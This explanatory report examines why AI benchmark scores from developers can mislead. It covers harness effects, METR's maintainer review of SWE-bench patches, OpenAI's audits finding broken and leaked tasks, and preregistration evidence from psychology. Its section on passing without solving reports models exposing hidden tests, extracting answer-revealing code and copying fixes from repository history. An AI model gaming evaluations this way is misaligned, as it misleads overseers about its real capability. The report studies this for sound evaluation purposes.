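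Splitting the results after the engineers have finished would miss some of the inflation. Engineers who read a failed attempt often rewrite the prompt to prevent that particular failure, so by the end every task may have influenced the wording. Measuring this effect requires keeping half of the tasks from the engineers while they work.

Epoch AI says a standardised harness is usually enough for comparing models, but judging the best that AI can currently do requires leading products such as Claude Code. The score in a developer's own coding product is relevant to a company that plans to use that product. A company that plans to build its own software around the model should expect a lower score, at least at first.

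No harness is neutral, including a minimal one. ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company the same interface, but it penalises models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a richer harness that let it write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and search programs for individual games. The people who set the human baseline had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

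### Changing the grader

In all the experiments so far, changing the setup also changed the model's answers. An experimenter who changes only the grader can score the same answers by a different standard.

Some benchmarks rely on a second language model. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it extracts and marks the answer, and on tau-bench it plays the customer. Epoch AI says the choice of this second model can have a sizeable effect on the score. A developer that runs the test itself makes that choice, and can compare several graders on the same answers before choosing one. Models may also learn to write answers that model graders score highly. Mowshowitz judged GPT-6.2 Astra "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not match what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but if it is right, a score from a model grader would overstate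 how useful the answers are.

The most careful experiment with human graders is METR's March 2026 study of whether code that passes the tests in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark would be good enough for the projects it was written for. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

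The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude 4.5 Sonnet (the newest). Of these, 265 had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch.

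METR counted a patch as rejected if it failed the tests, without asking maintainers about most of these patches. To check this shortcut, it had maintainers review 31 failed patches, covering 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one task, and allowing for such cases changed the results little.

The maintainers' acceptance rate was, on average, 34.9 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. But they also rejected about a third of the human-written patches, even though their projects had previously accepted them all. Reviewers are inconsistent and standards change, so a rejection doesn't prove that a patch is bad.

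METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, the acceptance rate for the human patches. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would get a corrected score of 50%. The correction reduced the average gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate to 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The average gaps before and after the correction imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks, and that maintainers would accept their patches on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

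The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% interval of about 55% to 81%. If the true rate were 55%, the corrected gap would be about 16 points, and if it were 81%, about 30. There is still a gap at either end of that range, but the data don't justify a figure as precise as 24.2 points.

The correction also assumes that maintainers reject good patches by a model as often as good patches by a person. Blinding the maintainers to who wrote each patch is meant to ensure this, but they could have recognised human patches that were already part of their own project. If they accepted those more readily, 68% is too high and METR's correction is too small, which makes the models look worse than they are.

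Other features of the study favoured the models. METR deleted leftover debugging files from the models' patches, asked reviewers not to object to missing tests, and told them that the patches had passed an automated check. The reviewers could not run their projects' usual automated tests, so they may have missed some faults.

The meaning of the gap depends on why maintainers rejected the patches. Some patches did not fix the bug or broke something else, so the tests had passed code that doesn't work. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. The benchmark score rose, but the share of patches that maintainers would accept hardly changed.

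Self-testing did not cause this gap between score and ability. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs, so no developer chose the tasks, the harness or the scoring rule.

METR does not regard the gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it, but the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR expects better prompting could fix many of the style problems reviewers complained about. The study covers only one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model dates from 2025.

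It is much less certain whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than corrected acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with a gap that is widening, stable or closing.

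## Audits for leaked questions, broken tasks and false passes

Benchmark auditors check whether models have already seen the questions and whether the grader rejects right answers or accepts wrong ones. These faults distort a score no matter who runs the test.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

When OpenAI helped build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and 500 made it into the benchmark. By early 2026 progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

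OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests require a detail that the task description leaves out. One task is to change how a tool draws diagrams, but its tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that uses any other function name fails. In another 26, the tests check for behaviour that the description doesn't ask for. One of these tasks describes a single bug in a mathematics function, but its tests come from a fix for three bugs. The last seven tasks have other problems.

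If no model could legitimately pass the 82 flawed tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 418 out of 500, or about 84%. Several models have since scored higher. CAISI measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 89.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, and a co-creator of SWE-bench congratulated Anthropic on Hacker News for a score of 93.9%. Even a model that passed all 418 other tasks would have to pass about 52 of the flawed ones to reach that score. The co-creator interpreted the result as a sign that the benchmark is saturated, as all benchmarks eventually are.

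OpenAI had noticed the same thing in its own model, GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's private reasoning included a suggestion that Django, the web framework used in the task, might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Django did add it in 4.1, so the model seems to have had information about the repair it was meant to work out itself.

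### How much "almost impossible" leaves open

A model can still pass an "almost impossible" task by luck if it has enough attempts. Suppose it has a 2% chance of guessing what the tests want on each of the 82 tasks. It would pass one or two tasks in a single run, but about 60 at least once over 64 runs, because its chance of passing each task at least once would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73%. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts GPT-5.2 had at the 31 tasks, so the count alone can't distinguish recall from luck.

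GPT-5.2 is also a stronger model than o3, whose failures determined which tasks the engineers looked at. A stronger model is better at guessing the name that a hidden test expects, since that name often resembles names already in the code.

For the same reason, a model might score above the 84% ceiling without a leak. If it can pass a share *g* of the flawed tasks that way, its ceiling is 83.6 + 16.4*g* percent. With *g* at 0.3, the ceiling is 88.5%, which is above CAISI's score for Opus 4.8 and about a point below its score for Mythos Preview. To reach 93.9% without a leak, a model would have to pass 63% of the flawed tasks and all of the others. A score of 86% is therefore weak evidence of a leak, but 94% is hard to explain without one unless the engineers who labeled tasks as flawed included many that a good programmer could have worked out.

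### Models that recite the answers

OpenAI also searched for leaks directly. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the official fix and 15 turns to get each model to reveal it, adapting its approach as it went. A judge model rated how much each reply revealed, and for the worst cases another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given away the answer.

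All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or repairs from memory. GPT-5.2 produced an official repair from a fragment of the task description, Opus quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini reproduced a task's description and repair when given only its ID.

This is strong evidence of exposure, and OpenAI saw the problem in its own models before its rivals'. But it doesn't show how many points exposure adds to a score. OpenAI published examples without the share of tasks each model could recite. It also said that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen, but didn't give a figure.

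A model can be exposed to a benchmark's contents without anyone deliberately training it on the benchmark. Django's code and release notes are widely available on the web, and training on them makes a model useful to people who work with Django. But the model's score on old Django bugs is a poor guide to how it would handle new ones.

Epoch AI has also changed its assessment. It once called the benchmark's error rate relatively low, but its SWE-bench page now carries the label "Flawed".

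### SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark similarly built from the histories of software projects. The same questioning had turned up fewer and milder leaks there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix from memory. But the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited that benchmark as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the results and withdraws the recommendation. Ganhotra points out that the recommendation had lasted five months.

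An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then had those tasks reviewed twice. In one review, AI agents repeatedly ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher then made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%.

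The faults fall into four kinds, which don't all push scores the same way:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | A working repair fails over a detail that nobody specified | Lowers them |
| Underspecified prompt | Hidden tests enforce a requirement that the model can't reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Misleading prompt | The description points to the wrong behaviour | Lowers them |
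| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete repair passes | Raises them |

Some of the faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions call for one space where the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows them fails.

The two reviews disagreed mainly about low-coverage tests, which are too easy to pass and so raise scores. The engineers chose these as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, and the agents for 4.1%, about 30. That difference accounts for 39 of the 49 tasks separating their totals. They nearly agreed on the number of unfairly hard tasks, about 180 for the engineers and 170 for the agents, though not necessarily on which ones.

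These figures also imply a maximum legitimate score of 75% to 77%, which a model would get by failing the 170 to 180 unfairly hard tasks and passing all the others. The best model scored 80.3%, so it passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that it should have failed. Either guessing or memory could explain that many passes more easily than it could explain 52 of 82.

In April 2026, before the audit, OpenAI published GPT-5.5's score on this benchmark with an asterisk to say that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Ganhotra found a similar footnote in Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7.

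### Auditors who look at failures

OpenAI chose its 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified because o3 kept failing them. It never examined the other 362, which o3 solved every time. Those tasks can't be impossible, but some of their tests may accept bad repairs. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro also used successful attempts, but it still relied partly on records of failures, and engineers never reviewed 445 of the tasks.

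An audit that starts from failures, like a developer that checks only failed attempts, will mostly find faults that lower scores, even if faults that raise them are more common. Suppose a model passes 350 of the imaginary 500 tasks, and 10% of its passes and 10% of its failures are undeserved. It then has 35 false passes and 15 unfair failures, so its correct score is 330 out of 500, or 66%. An auditor who checks only the failures will be right to change those 15 to passes, but this will raise the score from 70% to 73%, further from the correct score.

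False passes are probably not rare on SWE-bench Verified, given how often METR's maintainers rejected passing patches, although many of those patches worked and were just badly written. The engineers' higher count of low-coverage tests on SWE-Bench Pro suggests that this fault is easy to miss. Noticing that a good fix failed is easier than thinking of a case that no test covers.

The same caution applies to software that audits benchmarks automatically. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) built an agent that looks for hidden dependencies, gaps in the instructions and weak grading. When they excluded the tasks it flagged, average scores rose by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work.

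A rise of that size could mean that unfair failures are the more common fault. It could also mean that the auditor is better at spotting them, or mistakes some hard tasks for broken ones, since excluding failures raises the score whether or not they were unfair.

Auditors, like developers, make choices that can affect the results. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) studied audits that slightly alter a benchmark's questions to check whether the scores still mean the same thing. They argue that details of the auditor's software that don't appear in the published figures can by themselves produce the conclusion, and they demonstrate five ways this can happen in an audit of their own. The gap between 200 and 249 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro is a mild example of auditors' choices affecting a result, because OpenAI published both counts.

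### Testing with fresh questions

A tester can also check for leaked questions by writing new ones and seeing how far scores fall. The classic example is GSM1k (2024), a set of about 1,200 new school mathematics problems that researchers at the data company Scale AI commissioned to match GSM8K, an older public set. They compared the two sets on how many steps a solution takes, how large the answers are and how often people solve the problems correctly.

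The worst-affected models lost about 8 percentage points on the new problems, and some model families lost accuracy at nearly every size. The leading models of the time lost little. Models more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word also tended to lose more, which suggests that memorization caused part of the drop.

GSM1k is a good template, but it tested 2024 models on grade-school math problems. Matching the difficulty of a new test to an old one is much harder for research mathematics or large software projects, where few people can solve the tasks and nobody has solve rates for thousands of them. CAISI's PortBench, for example, uses fresh tasks, but their difficulty isn't matched to that of SWE-bench Verified.

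Another approach is to sort existing questions by date. LiveCodeBench, which Ganhotra cites as an answer to ageing coding tests, does this with programming problems. If a model's training data ended in June, problems from July onwards can't have been in it. In LiveCodeBench's first results, early DeepSeek coding models did much worse on problems from after about September 2023, while OpenAI's GPT models stayed fairly steady.

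A model may score lower on later problems because they are harder, not because the earlier ones leaked. A second model can help check this if its training data ended before either set was published, because neither set can have leaked to it. Suppose the suspect model scores 70% on the old problems and 58% on the new ones, while the second model scores 40% and 36%. The second model's odds of success fell by about 16%. If the suspect model's odds had fallen by as much, it would have scored about 66% on the new problems. Difficulty would then account for about 4 of its 12 lost points, and exposure to the old problems for about 8.

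That estimate assumes that harder problems reduce both models' odds equally, which may not be true. It is also noisy. If a model comes out two months after its training data ends, there may be only a hundred newer problems to use, and a score near 50% on a hundred problems has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Once the problems are public, the next generation of models can train on them, so the tester has to collect new ones.

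Comparing familiar questions with unfamiliar ones inside a single benchmark produces larger gaps. Riddell, Ni and Cohan, cited by Ganhotra, found a gap of 32% to 62.5% between the examples most similar to a model's training data and those least similar on HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP. But the programming problems most common on the web tend to be standard ones, which are easier even for a model that has never seen the exact question, so some of the gap would remain without any leak.

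Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, tried to generate fresh questions automatically. In their benchmark, ArxivRollBench, a model is given passages from newly posted research papers and has to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing ones or choose what comes next. The team plans to make a new edition every six months and release each one after a single use.

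Their measure of overestimation is an index and not a drop in points. For a public score *P* and a private score *Q*, its building block is

2(*P* − *Q*)/(*P* + *Q*),

and the full index adds two such terms, one for tests paired by subject and one for the rest. A model that scored 60% on every public test and 30% on every private one would get 0.67 for each term, or 1.33 in total. So when Liang and colleagues report values above 100% for the Qwen and Phi families, they don't mean that these models' entire public scores are fake.

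The index probably doesn't measure cheating at all, because the public and private tests require different skills. A model can know a lot of economics and still be bad at putting an economist's shuffled sentences back in order. The setup also capped answers at 50 tokens, a few dozen words, which leaves a reasoning model no room to work through a problem before answering.

That cap seems to have lowered some of the scores. On the sentence-ordering task in computer science, where guessing among four orders would give about 25%, Phi4-Reasoning scored 2% and Qwen3-14B scored 5%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31%. It is much more likely that the larger models failed to answer in the expected form than that they understand the papers less well than chance. Each such failure lowers *Q* and makes the model look more likely to have cheated.

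The private scores carry some information about ability, since their rankings correlate with Chatbot Arena's at 0.61 to 0.76. That makes ArxivRollBench a plausible rough test of ability. It is a much weaker measure of how much public scores overstate ability than GSM1k, which matched its questions to the public ones.

### FrontierMath's answer key

FrontierMath's problems are private, so they are less exposed to leaks than old bug reports, though OpenAI has access to some of them. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be safe. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

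Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones out of 350, which puts the final error rate after human review at 42%. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted these problems, yet the earlier, cautious estimate of the error rate was too low by a factor of four. A count of known errors is only a lower bound, and it will rise when someone looks harder with better tools. OpenAI also says that newer models make faults easier to find.

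A wrong answer key mostly lowers scores by marking right answers wrong, but it can also raise them. In the analysis that assumed 10%, Epoch AI counted 57% of the problems as already solved. If no model could pass a faulty problem, models would have had to solve almost every sound one by then. More likely, they passed some of the faulty ones, either because the fault didn't affect the answer or because a model made the same mistake as the problem's author.

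Scores from before and after the correction also aren't directly comparable. Some of the rise between them comes from the repaired answer key, so a reader who compares o3's 25% with a score from late 2026 will overstate the progress.

### Passing without solving

A model can also pass a task without solving it. When a benchmark is built from a project's history, the copy given to the model may still contain that history, including the official fix. According to The Decoder, some models had copied solutions from the history in SWE-Bench Pro, so the testing firm Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June 2026, before OpenAI withdrew its support.

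The models' ranking changed when Artificial Analysis switched to a different test, DeepSWE. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. On SWE-Bench Pro, Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31, against 64 to 84 on other tests. Copying by its rivals or the new tasks may explain part of the change, but we can't tell which from these figures.

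METR (2026) calls it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In June, it reported more detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. Some of the model's submissions contained code meant to expose the hidden tests, and in another task it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. Models from other companies also cheat. In its progress report of the same month, METR (2026) wrote that several apparently successful runs on long tasks, among the cases it had collected, involved some kind of cheating.

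A tester who catches such a run has to decide how to score it. Suppose a model honestly passes 350 of the imaginary 500 tasks, fails 125 and cheats on 25. Its score is 70% if the cheating runs count as failures, 75% if they count as passes, and 74% (350 out of 475) if the tester drops those tasks. Nobody knows whether the model could have solved the 25 tasks honestly. Counting them as failures assumes that it couldn't have, and counting them as passes assumes that it could. Dropping them assumes that they were no harder than the others, although a model may well cheat most where it is stuck.

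The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how cheating runs were counted. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating runs counted as failures, METR's usual rule, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Excluding those runs gave an estimate of 71 hours. Its interval was wide, from 13 hours to more than a year of round-the-clock work, because the exclusions left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

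The spread is much wider than in the imaginary case because a time horizon depends heavily on a few long tasks. On a benchmark of 500 similar tasks, 25 disputed runs can change the score by at most five percentage points.

After its evaluation ran into trouble, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. It based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it, so the outside evaluation relied in part on the developer's own results.

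Someone has to read the records of successful attempts to find cheating, because a cheating run that nobody notices counts as a pass under any scoring rule. METR also believes that the prompts in a harness and the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers may get different rates of cheating from the same model.

Fresh, private tasks don't remove the problem. Stewart (2026) mentions in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

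### What an outside tester inherits

An outside evaluator who runs SWE-bench Verified uses the same tasks, including their leaked repairs, unfair tests and lenient tests. CAISI did not help write the benchmark, and it still measured scores above 84%. Epoch AI left out 16 tasks, but this does not correct for tests that run properly and reject good repairs. Even when a developer's score and an outsider's score on the same test match, both can therefore be too high or too low.

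Rescoring on the sound tasks alone would help. Suppose two models each pass 350 of the 500 tasks. One passes 20 of the 82 flawed tasks by guessing correctly, and the other passes 60 because it has memorized the repairs. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first model scores 79% and the second 69%, so the first leads by about ten points despite the tie on the full benchmark. Leaks can still affect the 418, so even this comparison may overstate the second model's ability.

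Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to report a second score of this kind wherever part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest. But OpenAI published the findings of both SWE-bench audits without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders must repeat an audit before they can calculate the second score.

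## Preregistration: its record in psychology and its use for AI evaluations

Preregistration is a dated commitment to a plan before data collection. It can prevent some of the faults that audits find only after a score is public. Psychologists began using it in the 2010s, after learning that many of their published results failed to replicate. Their experience is the best available guide to what preregistration could do for self-run evaluations, though they still disagree about how much it has helped.

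### The replication crisis

The best-known evidence of the problem is *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015). The collaboration's 270 members repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008, using the original materials where they could get them. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a statistically significant result, compared with only 36% of the replications. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

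The replications had an average power of 92%, so if the original effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the 97 positive results would have been significant again. Only 35 were, which is too few for chance to explain. About half of the results replicated in cognitive psychology and a quarter in social psychology. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because the new team may have changed something that mattered.

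More recently, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues found similar results in a wider range of fields, from economics to education. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, they tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49% of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.10. Tyner and colleagues point out that some decline is inevitable, because they repeated only positive results, and a study is more likely to be positive if luck enlarged its effect.

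Two likely causes of psychology's replication crisis are flexible analysis, which Simmons and colleagues showed can produce apparent effects where none exist, and selective publication. Journals preferred positive results, so researchers often left negative ones unpublished. An AI developer does something like flexible analysis when it tunes its prompt on the test tasks, and something like selective publication when it leaves a disappointing benchmark out of its launch post.

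An effect in these studies is a difference between groups or a link between two measurements. Its nearest equivalent in AI testing is one model's lead over another, so the halving of effects doesn't mean readers should halve benchmark scores.

### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, a researcher fills in a form on a public registry, which adds a time stamp. The form asks for the hypotheses, the sample size, the rules for excluding data and the planned analysis. Readers can later compare the paper with this plan. The researcher can still run other analyses, but should label them as exploratory.

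This limits flexible analysis but doesn't prevent selective publication, since a researcher can register a study and never publish it. *Registered reports* address both problems. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, a journal reviews the plan before anyone collects data and, if the plan is good enough, promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers must then follow the plan, and even minor changes need the editor's approval. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

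### Fewer positive results

Registered reports contain far fewer positive results than standard papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) checked the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and in a random sample of 152 standard psychology papers. The data supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the standard papers.

Medicine shows a similar drop over time. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by one American agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. The American trial registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000.

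Both differences are very large, but neither comparison is randomised. Psychologists choose which studies to submit as registered reports, and they may choose the format for ideas they doubt, such as a famous result they suspect is wrong. In heart medicine, ordinary care improved around 2000, which left new drugs less room to help, and earlier drugs may already have achieved the easier gains. A clean test would randomly select which of a set of planned studies to register.

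A study with closer matching at least suggests that registered reports are not worse science. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports against 57 standard papers on similar topics. Half of the standard papers shared a lead author or a journal with their matched registered report. The researchers rated the registered reports much more rigorous and no less novel.

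### The contrary evidence

The case is weaker for ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish. van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, left registered reports out. They took 193 preregistered psychology studies and matched each with an unregistered one from the same year that cited much of the same literature:

| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
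|---|---|---|
| Share of positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Mean effect (correlation scale) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Median effect | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Based the sample size on a power analysis | 55% | 23% |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

Preregistered studies were larger and better planned than studies without preregistration, and these differences were statistically significant. The differences in positive results and effect size were not, and van den Akker and colleagues found no convincing evidence that preregistration had prevented flexible analysis.

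This doesn't show that registration is useless either. The 99% interval for the difference in effect size runs from 0.12 lower to 0.04 higher, so a sizeable reduction is still possible. The researchers also counted only the planned results in preregistered studies, but nearly every result in the results sections of the others, which had no plan to consult. Including minor findings probably lowered the share of positive results in the unregistered group. Earlier studies that looked only at the main hypothesis of unregistered papers found positive results in 79% to 96% of cases. Self-selection is a problem here too, since more careful researchers may be more likely to register.

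Registration can also fail because researchers depart from the plan without disclosing it. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) examined all 27 preregistered studies that earned a badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between early 2015 and late 2017. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation, 15 disclosed some and nine disclosed none. A deviation can be an improvement, but a reader who sees the badge and doesn't open the plan will assume the study followed it.

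Van den Akker and colleagues show how to handle a deviation from a planned analysis. They had planned to include hypotheses that predicted no effect, but left them out after realising that including them made the comparison unfair. They disclosed this and reported the result with and without those hypotheses, and it barely differed.

The most embarrassing case is a 2023 paper that praised such reforms. In it, Protzko and colleagues reported replications of 16 recent findings from laboratories that had used large samples, confirmatory tests, preregistration and open methods. According to the student magazine Spiegeloog, 86% of the replications succeeded, and the effects were 97% as large as the originals. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, argued that the method of calculating the replication rate had inflated it, and questioned whether the team had preregistered what it claimed. The journal,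 *Nature Human Behaviour*, retracted the paper in 2024 because the team had not preregistered the analyses behind its main claim, although the paper said it had. The researchers accepted that the statements about preregistration were wrong but disputed the journal's other criticisms.

The retraction doesn't make the 16 findings false. But even a flawless version of the study could not have isolated the effect of preregistration, because every laboratory used all four practices. Expert reviewers and editors also missed the mismatch between the paper's claim of preregistration and the registered document, so such a claim is weak evidence until someone compares the two.

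### An experiment with 2,430 versions

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) is the fullest proposal for bringing preregistration to AI research. It covers behavioural experiments, in which researchers test a language model with the kind of study psychologists run on people, to learn about its biases or how it negotiates.

To show how much the setup can matter, Vaccaro tested language models for *anchoring*, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the irrelevant number and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting that number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 defensible versions of one experiment. For each, she calculated an index that is zero if the number has no influence and positive if it pulls the estimate towards itself. People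 typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from clearly negative, meaning the number pushed estimates away, to above 1.0.

A researcher could therefore report strong anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. Vaccaro adds that the researcher could pick three models that happen to agree and present them as a robustness check.

The range shows how far someone could shift the result by deliberately searching, which is further than an ordinary researcher would shift it unintentionally. Some of the variation must be real, because models and questions can differ in how much anchoring they produce. With so many versions, the extremes are also partly due to chance, since the largest of a thousand independent noisy estimates is on average more than three standard deviations above the mean. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language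 models are prone to anchoring.

Her template asks researchers to register:

- the exact version of each model, the temperature and other settings, and the limits on tokens, time and retries;
- every prompt, word for word;
- how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests, and whether those results shaped the hypotheses;
- the main outcome, the statistical test, and the result that would count as support;
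- what happens to refused or malformed answers and, if a model does the grading, its version and prompt;
- every variant they will use to check robustness, with a promise to report them all;
- which outputs, data and code they will share;
- a declaration that data collection has not begun.

The plan can contain branches if the researcher writes them down first. One of her examples is to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20%.

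In arguing for preregistration, Vaccaro cites three papers as evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. One of them, by van den Akker and colleagues, found no significant difference in either. The other two, including one by Scheel and colleagues, support the claim, though both include registered reports.

Vaccaro thinks conventional benchmarks leave less room for this kind of search because the questions and the metric are fixed. That is fair for multiple-choice tests such as GPQA Diamond. But scores on SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, so a developer can have nearly as much freedom as an experimenter.

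### Commitments in AI testing so far

Few AI researchers preregister anything. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require it, and that the 2020 and 2021 preregistration workshops at NeurIPS, a leading conference, drew few submissions compared with the main event.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under one criterion, the developer must state what results would have changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For full credit, it must also say whether it preregistered that interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the standard's sample wording, a developer tells the British and American government institutes before testing that it will move the model to a higher risk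 tier if the model meets at least three of five conditions. One condition is beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, then graded three reports from spring 2025 against the standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None stated concretely what would have changed its conclusion, and none gave full details of elicitation. These were two of the seven criteria, out of 23, that no report met even partially.

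The developers had made some commitments in advance. OpenAI had internal thresholds, and Anthropic published one for each benchmark but did not say how it would combine results across several benchmarks into a verdict. The grading is also limited because the standard did not exist when the companies wrote these reports, and all three graders had helped to write it. The graders chose the companies with the most detailed documentation, so others at the time probably did worse. Newer reports may do better.

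Preregistration does not ensure that a lab chooses the best test format, as an example from the same review shows. OpenAI tested o3 on virology problems with one correct option per question, and it scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. After OpenAI's report came out, SecureBio, which created the test, recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct option. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. If OpenAI had preregistered the easier format, it would have followed its plan faithfully and still missed the improvement.

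CAISI says it committed to its benchmark suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is the right kind of commitment for an outside tester whose main finding depends on the choice of benchmarks. But the commitment appears in a figure caption, with no registered document for readers to compare with the results. The Protzko case shows why such a document matters. Publishing a dated list of benchmarks would have taken CAISI almost no effort.

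### Registering after private trials

An AI developer can rerun a short test for very little money without anyone outside the company knowing, whereas a psychologist who wants to try a study twenty times has to recruit twenty groups of people. The developer can therefore experiment in private, find the setup that works best, and preregister it as if it were the original plan.

The economist John Horton and two colleagues concluded in 2023 that preregistration has little to offer when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds", but Vaccaro concludes that low cost makes preregistration more necessary because it removes the natural limit on searching for a favorable result. Cheap reruns help outsiders check a result if they can get the model and the tasks, but rerunning the published setup doesn't reveal which other setups the developer tried.

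Registration after private trials still removes some of the inflation if the developer then runs the evaluation again and publishes the new result. Suppose a developer tries twenty equally good prompts on the imaginary 500 tasks, registers the one with the highest score and runs it again. The new run is no more likely to be lucky than any other, so the 2.4 points that the best of twenty gains from run-to-run luck disappear. Any advantage the prompt has because it happens to suit these particular tasks remains.

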